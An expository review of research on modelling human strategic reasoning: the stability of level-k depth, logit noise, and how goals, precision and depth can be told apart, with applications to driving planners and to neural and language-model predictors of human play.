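In the earlier merging example, the planner estimates a 50 percent chance that a stranger will yield. After observing a driver yield twice, it raises its estimate for that driver to about 78 percent, which is just enough to make merging worthwhile. If it meets the same driver at another merge and ρ is 1, it should merge at once. If ρ is 0.5, the probability of yielding is only about 64 percent and merging is worth about −4, so the planner should observe the driver first.

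### A trait or a response to the game

People differ in memory and in how easily they follow an argument, and these differences last for years. Each further step of reasoning about others relies on both, so depth probably also differs between people in a lasting way. In Costa-Gomes and Crawford's experiment, 43 people each matched a single rule exactly in at least seven games, so they can't have been drawing a new level at random for each game.

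*On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication* (Georganas, Healy and Weber, 2014) cites other evidence that depth of reasoning is a stable trait. In an experiment with 22 games, people's average level in the first half accounted for 37 percent of the variation in their average level in the second half, a correlation of about 0.6. Another study found that people who did not reason strategically in ten guessing games were also less likely to do so in the 11–20 game. Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson classed 35 of 48 people as stable, but their test was lenient. A person passed if, given their choices in three new games, the type estimated from nine other games had a probability of at least 15 percent. That threshold is below the 17 percent that each of the six possible types would have if all were equally likely.

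Depth could be a stable trait even if a person's level varies between games. A difficult game might lower everyone's level, but the people who reasoned furthest in an easy game would still reason furthest in the difficult one.

The opposing view is that a level describes what someone did in a particular game. People may work out a best response, go for the largest payoff, aim for a fair result or pick a number they like, and the game and its instructions influence which of these they do. Even people who reason in steps may take more of them when the stakes are higher or the opponent seems cleverer. This view can also explain the consistency that Costa-Gomes and Crawford found. Their 16 games were versions of a single game, and participants first read long instructions and passed a test on finding best responses, so anyone who had settled on a method by then had little reason to change it.

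### The same students in two families of games

Georganas and colleagues compared these views by having 116 students at Ohio State University play four "undercutting games" and six guessing games, without feedback. In the first undercutting game, two players each choose a number from 1 to 7. A player wins $10 from the other by choosing exactly one less than the other's number, except that 4 is the winning reply to every number above 4. Choosing 4 does best against random choices, so a level-1 player chooses it, a level-2 player chooses 3 and a level-3 player chooses 2. In equilibrium, both players choose 1.

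The guessing games came from Costa-Gomes and Crawford. In one of them, the player guesses between 100 and 500 with a target of 0.7, and the partner guesses between 300 and 900 with a target of 1.3. Players at levels 1, 2 and 3 guess 420, 273 and 382, and an equilibrium player guesses 210.

Georganas and colleagues classified each student as a level 0, 1, 2 or 3 player or an equilibrium player, choosing whichever made the student's choices most probable. They assumed that players above level 0 make exactly the predicted choice with some extra probability and otherwise follow the logit formula. They fitted this extra probability and λ separately for each student and level. They estimated one level for each student from all the undercutting games and another from all the guessing games, and then a separate level for each game.

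The table shows how often students had the same level in both parts of a comparison. ρ is the share of students who would have to keep their level, with the rest drawing one at random, to produce that many matches. The last column gives the share of student pairs in which the same student had the higher level both times, counting only pairs whose levels differed from each other both times. Chance alone would give 50 percent.

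| Comparison | Same level | Expected by chance | Implied ρ | Same student ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two undercutting games | 57.6% | 26.3% | 0.42 | 77% |
| Two guessing games | 34.7% | 31.1% | 0.05 | 53% |
| All undercutting games and all guessing games | 27.3% | 29.4% | about 0 | 48% |

Students' levels carried over fairly well from one undercutting game to another, but hardly at all between guessing games, and not at all between the two families. A planner that assumed each student would keep their level from the undercutting games would have correctly predicted the guessing-game levels of 29 of the 116 students, or 25 percent. (The table gives 27.3 percent because it weights the levels differently.) A planner that assumed everyone was level 1 would have been correct for 58. No result in the undercutting games would have justified a different guess, because whatever level students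 had in those games, level 1 was at least as common as any other level when they played the guessing games.

When both members of a pair changed level, they moved in opposite directions slightly more often than in the same direction. One family being harder therefore can't explain the mismatch alone, because students who changed level would then mostly have moved in the same direction.

The undercutting games may exaggerate how stable levels are. In three of the four games, levels 1, 2 and 3 correspond to the same numbers, so a student who simply liked the number 3 would look like a consistent level-2 player. The guessing games may understate stability, because levels were hard to measure there. Only 14 percent of guesses exactly matched the prediction for any level or for equilibrium, compared with 49 percent in Costa-Gomes and Crawford's data. When guesses match nothing well, the method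 tends to assign level 1, whose predictions are the least sharp. In Costa-Gomes and Crawford's data, two games gave the same player the same level 41.9 percent of the time, between the results for the two families here.

Georganas and colleagues suspect that their shorter instructions, with no test on best responses, made students less likely to reason in steps. They report in a 2012 draft that behaviour hardly changed when they altered a guessing game so that one choice was best whatever the partner did. Very few students made that choice. If students weren't looking for best responses, their estimated levels in the guessing games did not measure depth of reasoning, and the mismatch between the families of games is weak evidence about people who do reason in steps. A planner would still have a problem, because it can't predict which situations will make people reason that way.

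### Cognitive ability and depth

If depth is a lasting trait, other measures of ability should help predict it. The Ohio students took five short tests before the games: an IQ quiz, a memory test with strings of digits, three questions whose obvious answers are wrong, a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and a problem about bidding for a company. No test predicted levels in both the undercutting games and the guessing games. Students at levels 0 and 1 in the undercutting games were worse at reading emotions. In the guessing games, level-2 students did better on the three tricky questions than level-3 and equilibrium players. This is odd if a higher level means greater ability, but level-2 students also earned the most, because so many others were at level 1.

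Each student also chose a number against the person with the highest total test score and against the person with the lowest. In the undercutting games, students played at higher levels against the top scorer. Students' own test scores and levels were poor predictors of who would adjust to the opponent.

Gill and Prowse (2016), in *Cognitive Ability, Character Skills, and Learning to Play Equilibrium*, found a clearer link with ability in a larger experiment. They gave 780 students at the University of Arizona a half-hour test of pattern puzzles and split the students in each session into a top and a bottom half by score. The students then played ten rounds of a guessing game in fixed groups of three. In each round, whoever guessed closest to 70 percent of the group's average guess won $6. Everyone knew which half each member of their group was in.

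In the first round the two halves played almost identically, with average guesses of 42.9 and 43.6. But by the tenth round, the average guess was 4.3 in groups made up entirely of top-half students and 8.2 in groups of bottom-half students. In the last two rounds, all three players chose the equilibrium guess of 0 in 29 percent of cases in the top-half groups and 13 percent in the bottom-half groups.

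Gill and Prowse estimated levels from the second round onwards. They assumed that a level-0 player copies the group's previous average, so a level-k player guesses 0.7^k times that average. If the previous average was 40, players at levels 1, 2 and 3 guess 28, 20 and 14. The table shows the estimated average levels.

| Group | Top-half students | Bottom-half students |
|---|---|---|
| All from the same half | 1.97 | 1.63 |
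| Mixed | 1.76 | 1.52 |

Top-half students played at a higher level in both kinds of group, and only they clearly adjusted to their opponents. The level a planner would record for a top-half student therefore depends partly on who they are playing against.

These results support a trait component, but they wouldn't help a planner much with a stranger. The averages differ by only about a third of a level, and there was no gap in the first round, the only one that counts as initial play. However, Gill and Prowse cite two studies of one-off guessing games in which people with higher cognitive ability chose lower numbers, so the lack of a first-round gap may be specific to their experiment.

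They also gave 270 of the students a personality questionnaire. Students who were more agreeable and emotionally stable tended to play at higher levels, though cognitive ability had a larger effect. Gill and Rosokha later found some evidence that anxious students were more likely to be level 2, which conflicts with the result on emotional stability. A planner should probably not infer someone's depth from their personality.

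### Levels that rise with experience

Even if people keep the same rank, their levels may rise as they learn. Gill and Prowse's model includes students who gradually move up one level between the second round and the tenth. These students made up 60 to 66 percent of top-half students, in both kinds of group, and of bottom-half students who played among themselves, but only 28 percent of bottom-half students in mixed groups. Gill and Prowse suggest that losing to the others may have discouraged this last set of students. A version of the model in which nobody changed level fitted significantly worse.

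Gill and Rosokha's students changed in a similar way over their 25 repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Before each game, a student chose one of ten strategies for the whole game, such as copying the other player's last move or always defecting. In the first and last games, students also said how likely they thought others were to choose each strategy. A level-1 student thinks the ten strategies are about equally likely. A level-2 student expects others to choose strategies that do well against an even mix of all ten. So two students who always defect can be at different levels, the level-1 student defecting because others seem unpredictable and the level-2 student because she expects them to defect.

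Gill and Rosokha allowed beliefs and choices to fall short of a level's prediction by about 11 or 12 percent, measured in payoffs. They chose this margin to maximise the number of students who fitted exactly one level.

| Beliefs and choices fit | First game | Last game |
|---|---|---|
| Only level 1 | 14.7% | 7.6% |
| Only level 2 | 20.1% | 32.7% |
| Both levels | 34.5% | 25.6% |
| Neither level | 30.7% | 34.1% |

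The result holds when the students who fitted both levels are included. When Gill and Rosokha assigned each of these students to the level that matched their beliefs more closely, the share at level 1 fell from 41.6 to 28.9 percent and the share at level 2 rose from 27.7 to 37.1 percent.

Ability mattered here too. Among students who fitted only one level, about 70 percent were at level 2. An increase of one standard deviation in ability raised the chance of level 2 by 9 percentage points, and reaching the last game raised it by 22 points. Experience did not seem to help able students more than others, which is consistent with everyone learning while the ranking stayed roughly the same. But Gill and Rosokha studied the change only for the group as a whole, so their results don't show whether the same students stayed ahead.

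It is also unclear whether the students learned to reason further or learned what other people do. By the last game, they had seen the outcomes of 24 earlier games. A student who had mostly met defectors would expect defection, and in some versions of the game a level-2 student expects this too. A planner can treat the two explanations alike, because either way the person's behaviour changes and an old estimate of their level becomes outdated. The planner could let the hidden level change over time, as the penny-matching program did, but make increases more likely than decreases while the person is still learning.

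Some people's levels may be less stable than others'. Gill and Rosokha cite a 2022 study by Hyndman and colleagues that separated people whose beliefs stayed at one level across games from people whose beliefs changed. The first group had level-1 beliefs, while the second tended to have higher-level ones. Gill and Prowse's top-half students, who reasoned further on average, were also the ones who adjusted to their opponents. If this pattern is general, a planner can reuse an estimate of level 1 more safely than an estimate of level 2.

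### Even less is known about precision

None of these three experiments tests whether a person's λ carries over from one game to another. Georganas and colleagues fitted a λ to each student in each family of games but compared only the levels. Gill and Prowse assumed that everyone's choices were equally noisy, and Gill and Rosokha used one margin of error for everybody.

The indirect evidence on precision is mixed. Proto and colleagues, cited by Gill and Rosokha, found that people with higher cognitive ability made fewer errors in carrying out their strategies in repeated games. Since cognitive ability is fairly stable, precision may be partly stable too. But precision can also change within a session. In Gill and Prowse's model, the spread of guesses around a given predicted number shrinks by more than half between the second round and the tenth. This spread is measured in guesses, not payoffs,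 so it isn't the same as λ, but a planner would treat the change as rising precision. Zhu and colleagues found that precision also varies with a game's complexity.

### How to settle the question

Each student in these experiments took part in a single session, so the results can't show whether a person's level stays the same from one day to the next. A better experiment would have the same people play many kinds of game on several dates, then fit each person's level and precision in some of the games and use them to predict that person's choices in the others. If these predictions were no better than ones based on the population average, a planner would gain nothing from keeping separate estimates for each person.

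People should also play some of the same games again on a different date, without having received any feedback. Otherwise a weak link between games might only mean that the researchers had measured levels badly. If reliability is the correlation between two measurements of the same thing, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability in game A × reliability in game B).

If two measures have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, even a perfectly stable trait would produce an observed correlation of only about 0.32. This may partly explain why Georganas and colleagues found no link between their two families of games. Players' levels in one guessing game barely predicted their levels in another, so they were unlikely to predict levels in a different kind of game.

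The experiment would also have to control what people know about their opponents and how much money is at stake. For a driving planner, at least one task should involve driving, since a person's level in a game shown as a table of payoffs may be unrelated to whether they yield on a motorway. In the merging example, ρ would have to be almost 0.9 before the planner could safely skip observing a driver it had encountered before. The highest value implied by the Ohio experiment was 0.42, for nearly identical games that students played in the same session.

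## Can depth, noise and goals be told apart?

Different combinations of depth, precision and goals can produce the same behaviour, so a planner can misjudge a driver even if its estimate only has to hold for one merge. The planner in the merging example avoided this problem by treating the other driver's payoffs as known. A planner that also has to infer the payoffs must estimate depth, precision and payoffs only from whether the driver yields.

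### How one gets mistaken for another

Because the logit formula depends only on the precision λ times the payoffs, doubling the payoffs and halving λ leaves every choice probability unchanged. If a driver yields 73 percent of the time, an observer can infer that λ times the advantage of yielding is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. But the driver could have a λ of 0.5 and an advantage of 2, or a λ of 2 and an advantage of 0.5. Watching the same choice more often makes the estimate of the product more accurate but doesn't separate λ from the advantage.

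Researchers usually fix one of the two numbers. In their simulation of people leaving a room, Tian and colleagues set the precision λ to 1 for everyone while they inferred the rewards. This is harmless for predicting the same people in similar situations, but it can cause errors when a planner compares people. The product of the two numbers is about 2 for a driver who yields 88 percent of the time and about 1 for a driver who yields 73 percent of the time. A planner that sets λ to 1 for both will infer that yielding matters twice as much to the first driver, when that driver may just be more precise.

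Depth is hard to identify when two levels favour the same action. In the asymmetric matching-pennies game, row players at levels 1 and 2 make identical choices. Even when the levels favour different actions, noise slows the inference. In the merging example, if the planner knows λ, each yield multiplies the odds of level 1 over level 2 by e^(2λ), and each go divides them by the same factor. Starting from even odds, the planner needs to see yields outnumber goes by three to be 95 percent sure of level 1 if λ is 0.5, and by fifteen if λ is 0.1.

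The labels also depend on what the analyst assumes about level 0. Changing that assumption can move a cautious driver's label from level 1 to level 2 but may hardly change the predictions, so the driver's behaviour is weak evidence for one label over the other.

Unusual goals can make a driver seem to reason at a different depth. Suppose two drivers both have a λ of 0.5. The cautious driver is level 1 and expects the merging car to press on, so yielding is 2 units better than going. The courteous driver is level 2 and expects the merging car to give way, which makes going 2 units better, but also gets 4 units of satisfaction from letting someone in, so yielding is again 2 units better overall. Both drivers yield 73 percent of the time, and a planner that assumes ordinary goals will classify both as level 1. If the merging car then stops and waits, neither driver expects a conflict any more.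 The cautious driver now yields only 27 percent of the time, as the planner predicts for both, but the courteous driver still yields 73 percent of the time.

### Why more behaviour may not be enough

Observing people in more situations can clear up some of this confusion, as the stopped car shows, but more than one explanation will always fit everything a person does. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) shows how easily errors can be redescribed as preferences. In the game, a robot could take an action but doesn't know whether a person would want it. The robot can act, switch itself off, or let the person decide.

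Suppose a person with utility function u picks the better of two options with probability p and the worse one otherwise. Wängberg and colleagues prove that this person chooses exactly like a perfectly rational one whose utility function is u with probability p and −u with probability 1 − p. This holds because, with only two options, the worse one under u is the better one under −u.

Wängberg and colleagues use this redescription to simplify the mathematics, and they still judge the robot by u. A robot that took the redescription literally could make a different decision. Suppose the action is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the person makes the right decision 55 percent of the time. Acting without asking is worth 2 on average, and asking is worth 0.6 × 0.55 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.45 × 10 = 1.5, so the robot should act without asking. But if the apparent mistakes are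 real preferences, the person wants the action whenever they approve it, which is 51 percent of the time. Asking is then worth 5.1 and acting without asking only 0.2, so the robot should ask.

With three options, someone who picks the second-best one is maximising neither u nor −u, so this redescription fails. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give a more general argument. They model behaviour as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, combined with a decision procedure that turns those wants into actions. Even an observer who knew what the person would do in every situation couldn't rule out any reward function, because the decision procedure might ignore rewards and output whatever the person does.

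Such a procedure seems contrived, and people normally prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward function and the decision procedure together. They find that several contrived explanations are among the simplest. For a driver who brakes whenever another car edges over, one such explanation is that the driver wants nothing and brakes by fixed habit. Another is that the driver is rewarded for doing exactly what they do, and always takes the most rewarding action. These explanations are simple because they contain little beyond the information needed to reproduce the driver's behaviour, which any explanation must contain.

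A preference for simplicity can't rule out reversed goals either. The same behaviour could come from a driver who wants to avoid a collision and is fairly good at it, or from one who wants a collision and is correspondingly bad at causing one. The second explanation is almost as simple as the first, because reversing both the goal and the procedure adds very little to the program.

The argument depends on the programming language, because one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the contrived ones. They argue that the sensible explanation would have to specify the size of every bias in every situation, and that people disagree about what is rational. The result about reversed goals does not depend on this conjecture.

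Whether an observer needs to tell depth, noise and goals apart depends on what it is trying to do. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that no data will change the relative probability of two scientific theories that make identical predictions, but either theory can be used to make those predictions. Similarly, a car that only has to predict whether another driver will brake can use any explanation that predicts braking correctly in every situation. A machine meant to help the driver must also identify the driver's goal, because someone trying to avoid a collision and someone trying to cause one want opposite kinds of help.

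People often agree about what someone wants and when that person has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this agreement depends on shared assumptions that people did not learn from observation, called normative assumptions. One might be that people usually do what is roughly good for them, which would rule out the driver who wants to crash. Quantal level-k also makes strong assumptions: it allows only a few possible beliefs about others, and people above level 0 choose better actions more often than worse ones. An analyst who also limits the goals people might have can rule out the contrived explanations. But the cautious and courteous drivers both fit the model's assumptions, so a planner that allows for courtesy still can't tell from the first merge alone which one it is facing.

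### Inferring goals and limits together

Some researchers have added such assumptions and tried to infer goals and limits together. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) uses short walks through an imaginary town with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain. Its model allows for noise, false beliefs and temptation. To represent temptation, it multiplies the value of a reward d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), which rises steeply as the reward gets close. Someone may therefore set out for the café but give in when passing a donut shop. People who foresee this may take a longer route to avoid the shop.

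The model uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probabilities of many combinations of preferences, beliefs, temptation and noise. In one test, the walker ended up at a donut shop twice and at the café once. Without temptation in the model, the most likely explanation is that the walker prefers donuts and the café visit was noise. With temptation included, the probability that the walker prefers the café was 0.59, because the walker had taken a detour around a donut shop to get there. Assuming from the start that high noise is unlikely raises this probability further.

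When Evans and colleagues showed the same three walks to 50 people, 27 of them (54 percent) said that the walker preferred the café. This is about what guessing would produce, though Evans and colleagues count it as agreement with the model. In another experiment, 71 people wrote their own explanations for one of two walks. For both walks, the model and the participants agreed on the three most plausible kinds of explanation, though there were only four kinds. Neither experiment can show that the inferences were correct, because the walker was imaginary and had no real preferences.

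Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021), in *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*, jointly inferred drivers' rewards and intelligence levels from recordings of real traffic. They used 30 forced merges for inference and 15 for testing. They assumed each driver's reward was a weighted sum of progress, comfort and safety. Their method starts with random weights, estimates each driver's intelligence level from the recorded actions, adjusts the weights to make those actions more probable, and repeats the last two steps.

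They compared this with two methods that fix in advance how drivers reason, and the three methods inferred different goals from the same merges.

| Assumption about reasoning | Merging driver seems to value | Driver in the lane seems to value |
|---|---|---|
| Levels inferred for each driver | A balance of all three | Mainly progress and comfort |
| Everyone is level 1 | Mainly safety and comfort | Mainly safety and comfort |
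| Each driver responds to the other's known path | Mainly safety and comfort | Safety in some runs, progress in others |

Tian and colleagues find the first row the most convincing because, in their experience, drivers with the right of way leave safety to others. That is an assumption about what drivers want. Nobody knows the drivers' true rewards, so the researchers could only test how well each method predicted behaviour. The method that inferred levels correctly predicted who yielded 93 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for the method that treated everyone as level 1 and 60 percent for the third method. If each test merge counts once, these are 14, 11 and 9 correct predictions out of 15, so the advantage over the level-1 method could easily be due to chance. Even a perfect score would not have confirmed the inferred goals, because another combination of goals and levels might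 have predicted the same decisions.

### What a wrong model of people costs

The harm from a wrong assumption is easier to measure in simulations, where researchers know the true goals. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) simulated twelve walkers on small grids, each with seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. One walker planned perfectly. Five had a bias, such as giving in to temptation, looking only a short way ahead, or being overconfident about where a move would lead. The other six were noisy versions of these. An observer tried to infer the rewards from the walkers' behaviour. Its score was the percentage of the maximum true reward that a perfect planner would earn by acting on the inferred rewards.

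The observer used a neural network to represent how a walker turns rewards into moves. In some versions, the researchers trained the network in advance to imitate perfect or noisy planning. In others, the network learned from the walkers.

| How the observer models the walker | All twelve walkers | Perfect walker | Noisy but unbiased walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes perfect planning | 67.0% | 87.3% | 8.5% |
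| Assumes noisy planning | 79.7% | 73.9% | 90.7% |
| Learns from cases with known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.4% |
| Starts from perfect planning, then learns | 86.4% | 88.5% | 91.3% |
| Learns with no such help | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

Mistaking a noisy walker for a perfect one did much more damage than the reverse, probably because an observer that assumes perfect planning has to find a goal that explains every slip. But the damage varied a lot, and the same assumption still reached 86.7 percent for a noisy walker who was also underconfident.

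Learning without known rewards or a sensible starting point almost completely failed to recover the walkers' rewards, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. But this version best predicted what walkers would do. When the researchers moved the walls but kept the rewards, it predicted 72.4 percent of the perfect walker's moves, compared with 63.6 percent for the version that started from perfect planning. A model can therefore predict people's behaviour well and still be almost useless for inferring what they want.

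Shah and colleagues concluded that learning people's biases helps, but that the loss from using a neural network instead of an exact planning calculation is much larger than this gain. The exact calculation scored 98.1 percent for the perfect walker but averaged only 71.9 percent over all twelve walkers. That average was lower than either successful learning method's, because the exact calculation did badly with most of the noisy walkers. Their conclusion seems to hold only if the observer is right about the noise.

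A model that is almost right can also lead to large errors. If λ is 1, a driver who yields 99 percent of the time values yielding 4.6 units more than going. A driver who yields 99.9 percent of the time values it 6.9 units more. An observer that misjudges the rate of slips by less than one percentage point can overestimate this difference in value by half.

Biases can make goals easier to infer if the observer knows about them. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person near a hole can go for one of two rewards. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the observer can't tell from the move which one they prefer. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. Noise can also help. A perfectly precise driver who prefers yielding will always yield, however small the preference. If λ is known and finite, the observer can infer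 the strength of the preference from how often the driver yields.

Most of these methods also assume that the person has finished learning, although Gill and Rosokha's students were still changing over 25 games. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how an observer can infer the goals of someone who is still learning how to achieve them. They consider learners whose choices converge to the logit formula, and learners whose average results in the long run are about as good as the best fixed strategy would have achieved. They prove that some methods can infer the learner's goals with guaranteed accuracy, and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible.

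### What extra evidence can separate

Adding a reward of known size can separate the precision λ from the scale of the payoffs. Suppose a driver yields 73 percent of the time, and an experimenter adds a bonus worth 1 unit for yielding. The bonus raises the product of λ and the advantage of yielding from 1 to 1 + λ. If the driver then yields 82 percent of the time, λ is 0.5 and the original advantage was 2. If the driver yields 95 percent of the time, λ is 2 and the original advantage was 0.5. Both estimates are relative to the size of the bonus, so comparing two people this way assumes the bonus is worth the same to both.

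Stated payoffs can also show whether errors are random. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues asked people to imagine approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. Running a red light would mean a $500 ticket, and stopping would mean a fine for returning the car late. When the light had only a 5 percent chance of turning red, accelerating had the higher expected reward, but most people stopped. The logit formula can't predict this at any λ, because even at λ = 0 it predicts that only half would stop. When one option was much better, people chose it in 93 percent of trials, so they probably understood the payoffs and cared about them.

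Even when the payoffs are known, we can't be completely sure what people's goals are. In the model that Kwon and colleagues fitted, people stopped partly because they overestimated the chance of a red light and partly because they undervalued the reward for getting through. But some people may have disliked the idea of running a red light, whatever the fine.

Asking people what they expect helps to separate depth from goals. The cautious driver would expect the merging car to press on, and the courteous driver would expect it to give way. Gill and Rosokha used beliefs this way to distinguish between students who always defected, but for different reasons. Stated beliefs also let an analyst calculate each action's expected payoff without assuming a level or a level 0, and then estimate λ from the choices. But people's stated beliefs vary from moment to moment and often show deeper reasoning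 than their actions do. A car in traffic can't ask other drivers what they expect, though its designers can ask people in a simulator.

Games designed to tell the levels apart work best when there are many possible actions. In Costa-Gomes and Crawford's games, described earlier, players chose among at least 200 numbers, so someone guessing at random would match a given rule exactly in seven games out of 16 less than once in a billion attempts. In a merge, a driver who chooses at random has a 50 percent chance of doing what level 1 would do. A planner can get more information from a merge by recording when and how hard the driver brakes, if its model predicts different braking for each level. Level 0 needs a separate test, such as making the starting action more attractive without changing the best replies, as Arad and Rubinstein did.

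Response times might help when choices alone aren't enough. If people decide faster when one option is much better, a driver's quick yield would suggest a strong preference, and a slow one would suggest near indifference. But people may also be slow because they are reasoning through more steps or because the situation is complicated, so a response time is hard to interpret without already knowing something about the person's depth.

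Changing the stakes can separate goals that depend on them from goals that don't. Suppose every payoff in the merge doubles except the satisfaction of letting someone in. For the cautious driver, yielding is now 4 units better than going, so this driver yields 88 percent of the time instead of 73. For the courteous driver, going now gains 4 units, the same as the satisfaction from yielding, so this driver yields half the time. A driver who makes mistakes at a fixed rate, whatever the stakes, would still yield 73 percent of the time.

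This comparison assumes that the drivers' depth and precision stay the same when the stakes rise. If Alaoui and Penta are right that people think further when more is at stake, a cautious driver might move from level 1 to level 2, start yielding less and so be mistaken for a courteous one. Asking the drivers what they expected the merging car to do would help tell cautious drivers from courteous ones.

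## Explicit cognitive parameters or learned predictors?

A planner that only needs to predict people may not have to tell depth of reasoning, noise and goals apart. It can instead use a learned predictor, such as a neural network or language model trained on a large record of human behaviour, with few assumptions about how people reason. This may be more accurate, because a network can pick up habits that nobody has thought to put into a formula. However, a planner can estimate explicit parameters from a few choices, and people can inspect them. Explicit parameters may also still work in situations unlike any in the record.

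### Networks that read payoff tables

Jason Hartford, James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown built the first strong deep predictor of initial play, in *Deep Learning for Predicting Human Strategic Behavior* (2016). An ordinary network takes a fixed number of inputs, so it can't handle games of different sizes, and its predictions may change if the actions are listed in a different order. In Hartford's network, each unit holds a table with one entry for every cell of the game. The network calculates each table as a weighted sum of the tables in the previous layer, using the same weights for every cell, and then applies a simple non-linear function. Reordering the actions therefore only reorders the predictions. Other units fill each row or column with its highest entry, so that the network can compare a payoff with the alternatives. The network predicted people's choices better than the best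 earlier model, which relied on features chosen by experts.

In *Neural Networks for Predicting Human Interactions in Repeated Games*, Kolumbus and Noti (2019) found a similar advantage in repeated games that their networks had not been trained on. The networks predicted each player's next action more accurately than established behavioural models, and their predictions had more economic value. When the networks had only a short sequence of play, they needed information about the game to predict well.

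These successes don't mean that a predictor can ignore how players reason about others. In *ElementaryNet*, D'Eon, Murad and colleagues (2025) showed that Hartford's network, now called GameNet, can reason strategically even in the part that is supposed to represent level 0. They replaced that part with one that they proved can't reason strategically. On its own, the replacement predicted much worse than GameNet, but the two did equally well once the researchers added higher-level players who respond to level 0. An explicit model of reasoning steps could therefore replace the strategic reasoning that GameNet had learned.

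### Predicting well for the wrong reason

In the merging example, two choices were enough to change the planner's decision because the model specified in advance how each type of driver would act. Zhu and colleagues trained their network on tens of thousands of choices. However, a network trained on many people can also take a new person's first few choices as input and adapt its predictions, so the comparison is a little unfair. The explicit model's speed also depends on its assumptions, and if they are wrong, it will quickly assign high probability to the wrong answer.

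Explicit parameters have a clearer advantage when the planner does something unusual. Suppose that in recordings of ordinary traffic, drivers mostly edge sideways when they see the car behind already slowing. A network trained on these recordings could learn that edging sideways goes with slowing, and predict that the planner can make another driver slow down by edging sideways. A level-k model can also be wrong, but it at least calculates how the planner's move would change what the other driver expects.

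*Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026) shows that a network can predict choices fairly well without the information that produced them. In one set of simulated choices among four options, each choice depended on past rewards but not directly on earlier choices. A language model trained on both choices and rewards gave the chosen option a typical probability of 68 percent. One trained on choices alone gave it 62 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Earlier choices probably reveal something about the rewards, since a chooser tends to stay with an option that has given high rewards. But a network that has never seen the rewards can't predict how choices would change if the rewards were changed.

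Explicit models can also fit data for the wrong reason, as when a cognitive hierarchy model counts errors as level-0 play. But because the model is explicit, an analyst can see that assumption and replace it.

### Is noise only missing structure?

If networks can find patterns in what simpler models treat as error, the precision λ might measure the analyst's ignorance more than the person's imprecision. *Random Exploration is Random* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea using 1,270,695 trials from 1,392 people. The task did not involve playing against others. In each of 169,376 short games, a person chose between two slot machines with different average payouts. The experimenters dictated the first four choices to control what the person knew about each machine. The person then made either one free choice or six.

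With six choices left, trying the machine that looks worse can pay off later. Even on the first free choice, people followed the observed rewards less closely when they had six choices than when they had one. The standard model gives the probability of choosing machine a over machine b as

P(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[ΔR + αΔI + B]/η)).

Here ΔR is the difference between the two machines' average rewards so far, α is a bonus for the less familiar machine, ΔI indicates which machine that is, and B is a preference for one side of the screen. The noise η is the inverse of λ, and the fitted η was higher in the longer games. If this extra noise were a pattern in the choices that the formula misses, a more flexible model should predict the longer games almost as well as the shorter ones.

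The table shows how many first free choices each kind of model predicted correctly. The figures for networks are averages over several designs.

| Model | One free choice | Six free choices |
|---|---|---|
| Formula, same parameters for everyone | 80.7% | 73.2% |
| Networks, without knowing who is choosing | 81.1% | 73.1% |
| Formula, separate parameters for each person | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Networks, knowing who is choosing | 81.9% | 75.9% |

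Networks with no input identifying the person choosing did no better than the formula. Adding that input gained about two points, but the gap between short and long games stayed at about six. Carrying over information from a person's earlier games did not close it either.

Luo and colleagues suggest that the networks recovered some structure in the longer games, partly because the gap narrowed in a comparison using only each person's first game. But in that comparison the networks did worse than the formula in both the short games (82.8 against 88.1 percent) and the long ones (75.3 against 76.7 percent). The gap narrowed because the networks lost more in the short games. With only about 140 test games, this may be chance, but it is what one would expect if flexible models lose more accuracy than simple ones when data are scarce.

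The paper's title is a stronger claim than the one in its discussion, where the researchers acknowledge that a network can only find structure in what they recorded. Boredom, attention or where a person was looking might determine some of the choices that seem random. A planner can still treat those choices as noise, because it doesn't observe these causes either. Noise rose when exploring had more value, which is more useful for a planner to know and is another reason not to use the same λ in every situation. However, slot machines don't reason about the person playing them, so the study can't show how much of the apparent noise in games comes from a model misrepresenting players' beliefs about each other.

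### Language models as substitutes for human players

Researchers can use a language model to predict people without first training it on games. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) argue in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* that these models are already models of people, because developers design them to respond as a person would and train them on text full of information about how people behave. A planner could describe a situation to a language model and use its answer as the prediction.

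In guessing games, language models' answers often imply more reasoning than people's do. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including ChatGPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) reports that the models' guesses were around 18, compared with about 37 for people. With a multiplier of two thirds, a guess of 18 is right only if the average is 27, so a model that guesses 18 against people overestimates how far they will reason. But *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* reports the opposite error, with simulated players between levels 0 and 1, below the usual human results. A planner therefore can't correct for the difference by assuming people always reason less than a language model.

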